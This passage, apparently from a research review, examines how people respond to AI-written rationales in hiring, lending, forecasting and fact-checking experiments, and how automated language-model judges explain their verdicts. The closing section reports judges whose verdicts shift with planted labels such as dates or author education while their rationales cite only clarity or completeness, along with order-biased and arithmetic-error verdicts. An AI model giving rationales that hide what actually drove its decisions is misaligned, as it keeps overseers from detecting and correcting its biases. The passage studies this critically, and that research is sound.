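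For the first 20 candidates, participants did not see it either. Chen and colleagues then told them that the AI lacked it and showed it to them for the next 20, which gave them private information. The researchers had set the weights so that the AI would be more accurate than people in the first half and less accurate in the second.

Participants decided on each candidate twice, before and after seeing the AI's recommendation, and earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision. One group saw no reasoning, another saw brief reasoning with a single line of argument, and a third saw extensive reasoning with three lines of argument, all leading to the same recommendation.

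| Reasoning shown | Agreed with AI, first half | Agreed with AI, second half | Rise in accuracy between halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

All three groups used their extra knowledge and became much more accurate. In the second half, when participants had the better information, those who had read reasoning agreed with the AI about 4 points more often and gained less from the information.

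These figures also give an estimate of how correct and wrong overrides changed. Because every decision was yes or no, the rise in accuracy equals the increase in correct overrides minus the increase in wrong ones, and the fall in agreement equals the sum of the two. If the AI was about equally accurate in both halves, correct overrides rose by about 15 per 100 decisions without reasoning, 12.5 with brief reasoning and 12 with extensive reasoning, while wrong overrides fell by 3 or 4 per 100 in every group. The reasoning thus seems to have prevented some correct overrides, and it did little to prevent wrong ones.

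Part of the gap may exist because people who saw the AI's reasoning had less room to improve. They were already slightly more accurate in the first half, when the AI was the better judge. "Crowds out" is also a strong phrase for a loss of 2 or 3 points from a gain of 18.

The experiment made the reviewers' task easier in some ways than it would be in practice. They received their private knowledge as a number, and the researchers told them that the AI did not have it. A caseworker who remembers a phone call with an applicant has to work out for herself whether the system had that information. However, the participants were not recruiters, and they got no feedback that could teach them how good the AI was. Chen and colleagues think professionals might be better at resisting the AI's reasoning because they trust their own knowledge, or worse at it because the reasoning uses the authoritative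 language of their field.

### Overriding for reasons other than accuracy

Participants in the hiring experiment had no reason to override except to get the right answer. In practice, a reviewer may also override because she objects to how the system reached its decision.

*When Should Humans Override AI?* by Gallaga describes a study by De-Arteaga, Schoeffer and Kühl in which an AI system predicted from short biographies whether people were teachers or professors. The explanations highlighted either words relevant to the job, such as "research" and "schools", or words that indicated gender, such as "he" and "she". Participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the system when the explanation highlighted gender, because they suspected bias. Those overrides were no more accurate than the others.

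The participants treated what they had learned about the system as evidence about the person. If a model relies on the word "she" to predict that someone is a teacher, that is a good reason to audit the model. But the woman in this biography may well be a teacher, and only the rest of the biography can show whether she is. Someone who overrides predictions on suspicion alone will introduce some errors while correcting others.

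Accuracy isn't always the right measure of an override, however. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers, deciding on real $10,000 loans from a private American lender with the help of an AI's predictions of default. They were more likely to override the AI's profit-maximising recommendation when explanations revealed that the AI had penalised non-white or female borrowers. Such an override is a mistake when measured by repayment, so an organisation that scores its reviewers only on accuracy will count it against them. But it may be exactly what the reviewer is there to do if the measure is whether the lender treats applicants equally.

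Pay also affected whether participants looked at explanations. When their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the AI's predictions but avoided its explanations. The avoidance faded when Chan presented the explanations as purely financial or hid the borrowers' demographic details. Reluctance to do extra reading would not alone explain this change, since financial explanations also take time to read. Chan interprets the avoidance as wilful ignorance, in which participants preferred not to learn something that would make a profitable decision uncomfortable.

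Even if a bank offers a faithful explanation for every decision, its loan officers may choose not to open it, and a better rationale would not solve that problem. Infobae's *Los empleados no están cuestionando lo suficiente los consejos de la IA* (2026), a Spanish version of a *Harvard Business Review* article, reports Chan's advice that firms should train staff to review explanations and document what they find, and reward them for doing so, since access alone is not enough.

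In Chan's second experiment, people neglected explanations for another reason, a failure of contingent reasoning. They did not think through in advance what they would do in each case, so they undervalued explanations even when these complemented their private information and improved their decisions. For example, a loan officer who knows that an applicant has just found work should discount an AI's prediction of default if it was based on unemployment, but not if it was based on old debts. To value the explanation, she has to realize before reading it that it would let her distinguish the two cases.

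Reading explanations also takes up limited attention. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) used eye tracking to see where people looked when an AI suggested changes to a shift plan. Participants welcomed explanations, and several linked them to greater trust. With explanations on screen, they looked more at the explanation and less at the plan itself, which they needed to judge the advice. Neither their acceptance of the advice nor their confidence changed significantly, so the shift in attention did no measurable harm here. The shift is still consistent with the claim, which Wright quotes from the innovation study, that rationales replace independent checking.

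### Text without relevant content

A rationale might make a reader more confident because of what it contains or just because it is there. To separate these effects, researchers can use a placebo, a text that looks like a rationale but has no relevant content. One group sees the decision alone, another sees it with the real rationale, and a third sees it with the placebo. If the placebo raises confidence as much as the real rationale does, the rationale's content did not cause the rise.

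*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, stood in for human readers and made all 2,730 judgments. The same models had written the rationales by turning feature scores into prose.

In the placebo experiment, the model acting as reader estimated which of four ranges each forecast's error fell into and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The placebo was a fluent rationale for a different week.

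| Shown with the forecast and its data | Correct range | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No rationale | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Real rationale | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Rationale for another week | 45.8% | 3.90 |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text, not its content, raised confidence. Their data suggest this but do not establish it. The rise with the placebo was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.051), and the lack of a significant difference between the real rationale and the placebo (*p* = 0.12) does not show that they had the same effect. In a separate experiment on the same task, adding a real rationale to the full data did not raise confidence significantly.

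Confidence did not fall, which is the more informative result. A rationale for another week describes different figures from those displayed, so a reader who compared the two should have noticed the mismatch and become less confident.

Another of their experiments tested whether rationales keep readers from noticing a bad forecast. The researchers corrupted the data by making past winter consumption look low and past summer consumption look high. The forecasting model then made bad predictions, and the language models wrote rationales that presented them as sensible. The readers flagged 30% of these forecasts as unreliable when they saw no rationale, but only 15% when they saw one.

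Lukassen and colleagues describe this as a reduced ability to flag unreliable predictions, but the readers also flagged fewer genuine forecasts, 1.7% instead of 5%. They were six times as likely to flag a corrupted forecast as a genuine one without a rationale, and about nine times as likely with one. The rationales therefore made readers more willing to call any forecast reliable, with little sign that they made readers worse at telling corrupted forecasts from genuine ones. The result is still bad for an operator who depends on those flags, because the share of corrupted forecasts that went unflagged rose from 70% to 85%.

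These results are not direct evidence about people, since language models may be more or less easily swayed by fluent text than an engineer who knows the building. Lukassen and colleagues cite human studies by Shymanski and colleagues in which users found placebo explanations as satisfying as useful ones, but satisfaction is not the same as confidence or reliance. The innovation and hiring experiments had human participants but no placebo group. In the hiring experiment, though, three lines of argument raised agreement hardly more than one did, which hints that people were responding to the presence of reasoning rather than the amount.

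### More persuasive wording

The style of an explanation might matter as well as its presence. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) varied how persuasively explanations were worded. They recruited 320 lay participants online. Half predicted whether people earned more than a certain income, and half predicted whether students would pass a course. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Some saw only the prediction, and others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Each participant made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was correct.

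Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that more persuasive explanations would lower accuracy. These explanations didn't lower it, and no type of explanation raised it significantly. Participants followed the AI significantly more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave only a prediction. The increase with persuasive explanations was only marginal, and it tapered off when the wording became extreme. People may have found the exaggerated language unconvincing.

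Explanations led people to follow a mostly correct AI more often but did not make them more accurate. The gain may have been too small to detect. If an explanation raises agreement by 5 points on right and wrong predictions alike, and the AI is right 70% of the time, accuracy should rise by 2 points (0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5). An experiment with 80 people per condition could easily miss a gain of that size. The exploratory analysis suggests a more worrying reason, which is that participants who read explanations were worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Their agreement with wrong predictions rose at least as much as their agreement with right ones, and in some conditions more.

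Extreme persuasion also slowed people down, even though the timer started only after the full explanation appeared. About 30% of participants were more accurate than the AI when they saw the prediction alone or with a neutral explanation, compared with 23% when they saw either kind of persuasive text, but this difference was not statistically significant. The study is decent evidence that explanations increase agreement, and weak evidence that persuasive wording is worse than neutral wording. The increase in agreement is consistent with the experiment in which lay people judged moles.

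### Pooled results and professional reviewers

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses appeared in tasks that involved choosing between options, which is what most reviewers do. Combinations tended to outperform both the person and the AI when the person was the more accurate of the two, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Whether the AI provided explanations made no significant difference.

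Marusich and colleagues summarise an earlier meta-analysis of explanations, by Schemmer and colleagues (2022), as showing that explanations based on features or rules often do not improve decisions more than the prediction alone does. They also cite an exception, an experiment on mushroom picking at an art festival in which explanations helped.

The startup tournament fits the pattern in the 2024 meta-analysis. Gemini 2.5 Pro was far more accurate than the human forecasters, and according to Tech Times, adding their forecasts to the AI's reduced accuracy. But the researchers combined the forecasts statistically, and nobody read a rationale and decided whether to override the AI. The result shows that giving weight to poor human forecasts reduces accuracy, but it doesn't measure the effect of human review.

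Averages like these should lower expectations for written rationales, but they can't rule out benefits in a particular job. Most of the pooled experiments predate fluent rationales from language models, and a caseworker with a payslip can check a decision much better than a volunteer guessing a stranger's income. The evidence is also thin relative to the claims. Bug.hr's *Samo 0,7 % objašnjive AI testirano na ljudima* reports that researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory searched 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found that only 126 (0.7%) had tested their claims of explainability on people.

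The innovation study has the most direct evidence on domain experts. Its 72 expert screeners responded to rationales in much the same way as the other 156. However, "expert" meant that someone worked for, sponsored or reviewed for MIT Solve, and Wright blurs even that distinction by describing all 228 as "experienced evaluators". These experts know the competition well but may know little about the medical device in a particular proposal. The finding therefore applies best to generalists who screen applications outside their own field, such as grant officers, and less well to specialists who can recognise a false technical claim.

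The hiring and persuasion experiments give no basis for estimating the size of the effects on domain experts, because the lay participants had no professional knowledge to help them resist the explanations. It is more plausible that experts would be affected in the same direction, since explanations also misled medical students, although physicians were harder to mislead.

Chan's result about incentives may apply to professionals better than any of these, because it doesn't depend on the participants' ignorance. A loan officer whose bonus depends on repayment has the same reason as a participant to avoid an awkward explanation, though her legal duties and her employer's rules may give her reasons to read it. A bank could test this by comparing how often officers on repayment bonuses and officers on flat salaries open the explanations.

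## Experiments on how rationales are presented

Most of the experiments so far compared a rationale with no rationale. An organisation that gives its reviewers written rationales must also choose a format. It can show one argument or both sides, add sources, state how sure the model is, or withhold the recommendation until the reviewer has answered. Researchers have tested these choices mostly on lay people answering exam questions or checking facts. A hospital can therefore use the results to decide which formats to try, but they are a less reliable guide to how its radiologists would respond.

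### Arguments for and against an answer

A one-sided rationale leaves readers to think of the objections themselves. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether supplying the objections helps. The participants were high-school graduates, and the problems came from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Most participants could follow a solution in maths, physics or chemistry but could not have produced one. Each judged eight answers from the language model DeepSeek-R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

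The experiment compared five formats, with 25 people in each. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other four groups also saw either the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a post-hoc rationale for the answer, or a post-hoc rationale with reasons the answer might be right and reasons it might be wrong.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Accepted answers that were wrong |
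|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 45.8% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 46.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 49.0% | 43.6% |
| One-sided rationale | 74.0% | 42.0% | 43.9% |
| Two-sided rationale | 67.7% | 53.1% | 40.9% |

(Because half the answers were wrong, the share of wrong answers rejected should equal twice the overall accuracy minus the share of right answers accepted. Slightly different totals elsewhere in the paper give 47%, 45%, 48%, 42% and 53% by this method.)

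Traces raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. These figures don't support Palod and colleagues' claim that traces, like one-sided rationales, are "persuasive but not informative". The paper's own measure of false trust, in the last column, is worst for people who saw no rationale. Palod and colleagues attribute this to participants knowing too little to judge an answer on its own. That may be so, but it means every kind of rationale helped them a little.

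The evidence for the two-sided format is better, though modest. Participants accepted significantly fewer wrong answers with it than with the one-sided rationale, and judged significantly more answers correctly than people who saw no rationale. However, the trace produced the same overall accuracy as the two-sided format. Participants also accepted fewer wrong answers with the two-sided format than with no rationale, but that difference could be due to chance (P = 0.156).

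The two-sided format also looks better because the AI was wrong half the time. Suppose the AI were right 90% of the time and people accepted and rejected answers at the same rates as before. In 1,000 decisions, readers of two-sided rationales would accept 11 fewer wrong answers than readers of one-sided ones but reject 57 more right ones. That is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer is at least five times as bad as rejecting a right one. Missing a cancer could be that much worse, especially if rejecting a right answer only means that the radiologist takes a second look.

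The objections may not be very specific. In one example from the paper, the AI had solved an integral correctly. The case against its answer listed mistakes that would have made the answer wrong, such as forgetting a factor of one half, but did not identify any that the AI had made. A model can attach such warnings to any answer. They may make a reader more careful, but they don't show her which step to check.

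Participants' opinions were a poor guide to which format worked. They said the one-sided rationale helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the trace, although a different model had written the one-sided rationale after the answer had been produced. Participants accepted 87% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they did not. The published rates imply that 45% of answers were wrong when participants found the trace helpful and 56% when they did not, so they relied on their impression of the trace more than its weak link to accuracy justified.

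Participants who said they knew the answer to a problem immediately may be the most relevant to professional reviewers. They judged 80.0% of answers correctly when they saw only the answer and 61.5% when they saw arguments on both sides. This group made few judgements and the difference could be due to chance, but it is still a reason to test two-sided rationales on specialists before adopting them.

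### Sources and contradictions

An organisation can also give reviewers outside evidence to check a rationale against. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered difficult objective questions with help from a fictional AI model called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with clickable sources.

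Explanations made people rely more on Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources also increased reliance on right answers, but less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. Results were worse among physicians who saw citations, most of whom gave up a right answer when a cited passage seemed to support a wrong one.

The quality of the sources may explain part of the difference. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) describes a question-answering experiment in which sources reduced overreliance even though participants opened at least one only 22% to 28% of the time. The researchers chose sources with correct information, so anyone who opened one beside a wrong answer could discover the error. The physicians, by contrast, received passages that a system had selected to support its own answer.

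Warren and colleagues suggest that people may have responded more to the credibility of the linked sites than to their content. This could explain why people relied more on right answers, but not why they relied less on wrong ones, since a link to a reputable site should make a wrong answer more convincing too. The minority who opened the links could account for much of the fall in overreliance. If a quarter of readers open a source and all of them reject the wrong answer as a result, overreliance can fall by up to 25 percentage points.

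Contradictions also helped participants in Kim's experiment, who relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or absent. The contradictions had arisen naturally in the AI's responses, so the questions with contradictory explanations may have differed in other ways too. Still, the result is a reason not to tidy up rationales too much. If a model removes a contradiction when it summarises a trace, the reviewer loses a sign that something is wrong.

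Warren and colleagues made sources easier to use. They asked 208 online workers to assess an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, with two documents available in the same window. In a small pilot, participants had read the documents and largely ignored the AI. The researchers therefore changed the question from whether each claim was true to whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. They also limited participants to five minutes per claim.

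Participants said the documents were the most useful information, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. They used the documents less when they also had a written explanation, but went back to them when the explanation seemed flawed. Written reasons also drew some attention away from the evidence in the nurse-scheduling study. Every group could open the documents, so the experiment does not show how much access to them improved decisions.

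More detailed sourcing may make experts more cautious without changing what they do. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that splits an AI's answer about scientific papers into separate claims, matches each to evidence in the papers, and marks unsupported claims. Twenty-six researchers edited AI-written text with this interface and with ordinary citations. They trusted the AI less after using the detailed interface, but they changed about as much of its text as they did with ordinary citations.

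Martin-Boyle and colleagues conclude that participants kept relying on the AI to avoid a tiring task. This is plausible because participants had limited time and found the interface cluttered. However, the amount of editing is a crude measure of reliance, since a researcher may fix the only important error by deleting one false sentence.

### Flawed steps and confident wording

People may say they read rationales to check them but still respond more to their tone. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, showed 68 online participants six answers to factual questions, each with a step-by-step rationale. Three of the rationales contained a deliberate error. Some rationales ended with a statement that the model was confident in its reasoning, some with a statement that it was unsure, and some with neither.

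Participants accepted 94% of answers when the rationale was sound and 86% when it was flawed. They accepted 96% after a confident sentence and 84% after an unsure one. The sentence about confidence changed acceptance more than a mistake in the reasoning did (12 points compared with 8), even though the researchers assigned that sentence without regard to whether the rationale was sound.

It made no significant difference whether the rationale appeared with the answer, after a short delay, or only when the participant clicked a button. With 22 or 23 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from making reviewers ask for a rationale.

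Participants described using the rationales in a way that resembled auditing. They checked whether the model had considered the right factors, looked for the step where it went wrong, and became suspicious when the reasoning did not match the answer. They did this especially when they knew little about the subject. They wanted rationales to include separate steps, supporting evidence, honest statements of uncertainty, and a short summary that they could expand.

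A flawed rationale can accompany a correct answer. In one example, the model's answer is correct that Miami is not on the American West Coast, but its rationale places Miami in California before mentioning the Atlantic. A participant who noticed the mistake and rejected the answer would have been wrong. If the other questions followed the same pattern, the lower acceptance of flawed rationales was underreliance.

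Sun and colleagues also write that flawed rationales reduced trust more than showing no rationale would have, but every participant saw rationales, so the experiment could not have measured this. The experiment is better evidence about the effect of wording. Before a hospital lets its software label outputs as confident, it should check that those outputs are right more often than the others.

### Visual puzzles and verbal problems

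Written rationales did best in this group of experiments on law-school admission questions. *The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared these questions with visual puzzles in which people choose the panel that completes the pattern in a grid of shapes. Both experiments had 20 people per group, and the AI was right on 60% of the items. The table gives results for three of the formats. "Recovery" means rejecting a wrong AI answer and choosing the right one.

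| Task and format | Accuracy | Right AI answers accepted | Recovery from wrong AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, AI-written rationale | 57.0% | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Puzzles, probability for each option | 60.5% | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| Logic, answer alone | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Logic, AI-written rationale | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Logic, probability for each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

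On the puzzles, people who read rationales were the least likely of any group to recover from a wrong answer, and their accuracy was only slightly higher than the 53.5% scored by people who saw the answer alone. On the logic problems, people with rationales accepted more right answers, recovered from more wrong ones, and outperformed the AI, which scored 60%. Short rationales by human experts helped much less, and people who read them scored 55.5%.

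The logic result fits well with the argument that rationales help when readers can verify the answer. The question contains everything needed to test a step, so a reader can compare the rationale with the text sentence by sentence. The puzzle result fits less well, because rationales contributed little even though a rule such as "each row adds one triangle" should be much easier to check than to discover.

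Cohen and colleagues suggest that checking was hard because readers had to translate sentences back into shapes and positions. They did not measure this effort, but in the maze experiments, similarly, a highlighted route helped and directions in words did not. The rationales may also have been poor. The model that wrote them sometimes had trouble counting the shapes, so the researchers added the counts to some of its prompts.

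The recovery rates also exaggerate the contrast between the two tasks. A puzzle had eight options, and people working alone solved only 24.6%. Someone who spotted every AI error and then solved the puzzles at that rate would recover from only about a quarter of the errors. People may therefore have spotted more of the AI's errors on the puzzles than the 16.2% they recovered from. A logic problem had four options, so someone who rejected the AI's answer and guessed among the other three would be right a third of the time. Showing probabilities may have raised recovery partly by pointing people to the second most likely option.

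Comparisons between formats are also less reliable for the puzzles than for the logic questions. The puzzle rationales came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the probabilities from a specialised image model, and the researchers chose items separately for each group, so the groups could have seen different puzzles and errors. The logic experiment used one set of ten questions, which makes its 24-point gain from rationales more convincing, although a group of 20 is still small.

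The researchers also asked the model to explain its chosen answer in a few lines for the puzzles, but to comment on every option for the logic problems. Readers of the logic rationales may therefore have benefited from seeing the alternatives discussed, and not only from having a verbal explanation of a verbal problem. Repeating the puzzle experiment with a comment on every panel would help separate these two possible effects.

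### Answering first and weighing every option

Some designs change the order of the work instead of the text of the rationale. In a *commit-first* design, the reviewer records her own answer before she sees the system's. This is one form of cognitive forcing, the term Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) use for steps that make people think before they accept advice. Their paper, *To Trust or to Think*, reports that such steps can reduce overreliance.

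In the experiments, physicians seemed to defer more to the AI when they saw its advice before answering, but many who answered first still trusted misleading citations.

Another experiment by Cohen and colleagues suggests that people are more likely to keep their first answer when they are confident in it. Twenty-seven people solved visual puzzles, saw the AI's answer, and then saw either a written explanation or a heatmap. They could change their answer after each of these two steps. When the AI's answer differed from theirs, those who had been least confident switched to it 81.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% for those who had been most confident.

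Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's helps only if confident people are more often right. The primary care physicians' confidence without AI had almost no relation to their accuracy, so committing first might have made some of them defend mistakes. In the puzzle experiment, seeing the explanation after the AI's answer raised participants' average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 but did not improve their accuracy, which was 49.8% before the explanation and 48.8% after it.

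Tim Miller proposed *evaluative AI*, a design in which the system presents evidence for and against each possible answer but doesn't recommend one. For the chest X-ray, it might list the fever as evidence for pneumonia, a normal-sized heart as evidence against heart failure, and the absence of an older film as a reason not to rule out a scar. The radiologist would have no recommended diagnosis to defer to, and she would see alternatives that a one-sided rationale leaves out. But the software would still choose which evidence to list, and the design doesn't ensure that this evidence accurately reflects how the software works.

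The experiments with two-sided rationales and logic problems are the closest tests described here, but participants in both still saw the AI's answer. The results offer some support for discussing alternatives, but cannot show the effect of removing the recommendation. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite controlled trials in which removing direct answers reduced overreliance, but often slowed people down and did not reliably improve appropriate reliance.

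All of these designs take a lot of time. Palod and colleagues allowed up to 250 words for each side of the argument. At that length, a radiologist reading 240 words a minute would need about 80 minutes to read both sides for forty scans. Commit-first review takes even longer when the case is complicated, because the reviewer has to do the whole task before the system can help. The caseworker with a hundred-page file would therefore lose the main advantage of a rationale that directs her to one payslip.

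An organisation could save time by asking for human judgement only when the model is unsure. Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate decisions would have been if the puzzle system had decided alone whenever its top two probabilities were more than 10 points apart, and had otherwise used the participant's answer. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% when participants saw the probabilities and made every decision. But nobody would have reviewed the system's confident mistakes. The method would also have helped little with the logic problems, where the model often gave its answer a very high probability whether or not the answer was right.

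Another option is to require experts to answer before seeing the recommendation, but only on a random sample of cases. If a bank did this for one application in twenty, the extra work would be small, and the bank would learn how often its officers gave up right answers and how often they corrected wrong ones. The bank would have to prevent officers from choosing which files were sampled. Officers would still recognize those files by the blank recommendation, and might take more care with them than with the rest.

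## Reviewing the rationales of automated judges

Suppose a clinic uses a language model to draft replies to patients' questions about diet, and a second language model, the automated judge, grades every draft before it goes out. The developer gives the judge instructions and criteria, such as accuracy, safety and clarity. The judge receives the patient's question and the draft, and returns a pass or fail verdict with a rationale of two or three sentences.

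Judges can also score an answer from 1 to 10 or pick the better of two. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the standard prompt for comparing two answers lists criteria such as accuracy and depth, and asks for a short explanation before the verdict. *JudgeBench* (2024) includes one judge that gives a preference without explanation and another that writes its own answer to the question before analysing both candidates.

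A clinic uses an automated judge because its dietitian can't read every draft. She can check a sample of verdicts and overrule the wrong ones, but this corrects only those verdicts. She can also rewrite the criteria, which affects every later verdict. If the rationales often cite missing detail, she might revise the criteria so that the judge no longer penalizes it. But if something else caused the verdicts, the new criteria will not fix the problem and may create another. Errors can spread further when developers train models on a judge's preferences, a use that *FairJudge* (2026) describes alongside evaluation.

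### Votes that changed after reading GPT-4's reasons

In an early study of how people respond to an automated judge's reasons, Zheng and colleagues had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare chatbots' answers to 80 open-ended questions, each with a follow-up. On the initial questions, with ties excluded, the GPT-4 judge agreed with people 85% of the time and people agreed with each other 81% of the time.

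In a study by Zheng and colleagues, people saw GPT-4's judgment when it differed from their own vote. They called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4 may help people judge better.

GPT-4's reasons may have corrected some votes, but we can't tell from these figures whether people switched to better answers or were merely persuaded. Only people who disagreed with GPT-4 saw its reasons, so any change of vote would bring them closer to GPT-4. If people disagreed with it in a third of cases and switched in 34% of those, agreement would rise from 67% to 78% whether or not the new votes were better. Nobody who already agreed with GPT-4 saw an argument for the other answer. Many of the questions also had no correct answer to check the votes against.

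But in at least 41% of cases, people found the judgment reasonable and still kept their vote, which makes sense when both answers are decent.

In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 gave rationales that could have persuaded people of either verdict. The researchers showed it two answers about business etiquette in Japan in both orders, and it preferred whichever came first. Each time, it said the preferred answer was more detailed and covered a wider range of topics, such as dress code in one case and avoiding eye contact in the other. Those topics do appear in the answers it credited. A reader who saw only one rationale could therefore check it against the text without learning that the order had decided the verdict.

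In a test with pairs of very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time, although it was instructed to ignore the order. Pairs on which its verdict reverses would make a good test of persuasion, because GPT-4 has already written a rationale for each side. Researchers could show each rationale to a random half of the readers. If readers leaned towards the answer their rationale favoured, the rationales would be persuading them, since everyone would see the same answers.

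Readers can use a rationale to correct a verdict on a maths question. In another example, GPT-4 judged two answers about the total price of some books. It listed the subtotals correctly as $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295, the figure in one of the answers. The correct total is $280, which GPT-4 found when the researchers asked it the question separately. Anyone who adds up the subtotals can confidently overrule the verdict.

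Changing the prompt made GPT-4 less likely to accept wrong answers to maths questions. In 20 trials, it accepted a wrong answer 14 times with the standard prompt, 6 times when it had to solve the problem before grading, and 3 times when the prompt included an answer GPT-4 had worked out separately. An expert who notices the same arithmetic error in several rationales can therefore do more good by changing the grading procedure than by overruling each verdict.

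### What dietitians and psychologists noticed

*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) studied specialists reviewing clinical advice rather than graduate students comparing chatbots. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists took part. In each field, the specialists and a GPT-4 judge compared pairs of answers by GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo to 25 questions.

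| Agreement on which answer was better overall | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists with the judge | 64% | 60% |
| Specialists with the judge when told to act as an expert | 68% | 64% |
| Specialists with each other | 75% | 72% |

Two people who chose at random would agree half the time, so 60% is low. But the sample is small. The judge's percentages are all multiples of 4, as they would be if each of the 25 questions supplied one comparison. If the researchers counted that way, telling the judge to act as an expert raised its agreement by only one question in each field, and the 95% confidence interval for the 64% runs from about 45% to 80%. The study therefore doesn't establish that the judge agreed with specialists less than specialists agreed with each other. Its rates also don't apply to current judges, which use much newer models.

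The specialists' comments are more useful than the percentages. One dietitian rejected a misleading claim that carbohydrates alone raise a health risk. Another objected to an answer that failed to stress the dangers of a ketogenic diet for someone with diabetes. A psychologist called an answer harmful because it gave the person a probable diagnosis from a couple of vague symptoms. Szymanski and colleagues report that the judge did not flag the serious problems the specialists raised. Its explanations often repeated details from the answers and focused on whether the answers followed the instructions.

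A dietitian who checked only the details that the judge's explanation mentions would miss such errors. The explanations in this study were also post-hoc, since the researchers asked the judge for its reasons only after it had chosen.

Some disagreements were about standards rather than facts. The judge tended to treat longer answers as clearer, whereas specialists often wanted short answers in plain words. One psychologist noted that too much information might worry a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder. The clinic could address this by adding a criterion for brevity. A new criterion is less likely to help when the judge lacks the information to recognize dangerous advice, unless a specialist adds that information to the instructions.

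### Labels that change the verdict

A judge may also respond to details outside its criteria. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) applied the planted-cue method to judges by attaching invented labels to 200 pairs of texts. Half of the pairs were explanations of factual topics, and half were short stories. The labels dated a text to 1950 or 2025, or attributed it to an expert, a human, a language model or an unknown source.

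GPT-4o chose the first explanation 72% of the time when it was labeled 2025 and the second was labeled 1950, but 42% of the time when the labels were swapped. It chose the first explanation 62% of the time when that explanation was credited to an expert and the second to an unknown source, compared with 44% in the reverse case. The reasons given by GPT-4o and the other judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, never mentioned the labels and instead cited qualities such as clarity and completeness.

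The 30-point difference for dates is a net figure. Some verdicts may have moved towards the older label while more moved towards the newer one. With 100 pairs, selection rates of 72% and 42% mean that swapping the labels changed between 30 and 86 verdicts.

A date is sometimes relevant. A scientific explanation from 1950 could well be out of date, and a careful human judge might hold that against it. A judge that takes the date into account should give it as a reason, so that an expert can decide whether it matters. There is less reason to consider the date when judging stories, but GPT-4o still favoured the newer label by 16 points.

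*The Judge Who Never Admits*, a follow-up study by Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), tested six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The table gives some of the results. A positive shift means the judge favoured text labelled as new or as written by someone educated, Black or male.

| Label and judge | Type of text | Net shift in verdicts (points) | Rationales that mention the label |
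|---|---|---|---|
| Date, GPT-4o | Explanations | 30 | 0% |
| Date, Claude 3 Haiku | Stories | 71 | 0% |
| Date, Qwen3-235B | Explanations | 32 | 57% |
| Date, Qwen3-235B | Stories | 29 | 5% |
| Education, Qwen3-235B | Stories | 74 | 13% |
| Ethnicity, Qwen3-235B | Explanations | −3 | 46% |
| Gender, GPT-4o | Explanations | 2 | 0% |

The first two rows clearly show undisclosed influence. The third is harder to interpret, because the last column counts all rationales, including those for verdicts that the label didn't change. Qwen3's rationales mentioned the date 57% of the time, which could have included every case where it changed the verdict, or mostly cases where it didn't. In the fifth row, at least 74 of the 100 verdicts changed with the education label. Even if every mention of the label was in a rationale for one of those verdicts, more than four in five of those rationales didn't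 mention it.

The ethnicity row shows the opposite problem. Qwen3's rationales often mentioned the author's supposed ethnicity, but the net change in its verdicts was very small. A reviewer who saw ethnicity in a rationale would reasonably suspect bias and might override the verdict, as participants did when explanations highlighted gendered words. The label may still have affected individual verdicts, because changes in opposite directions would cancel out in the net figure.

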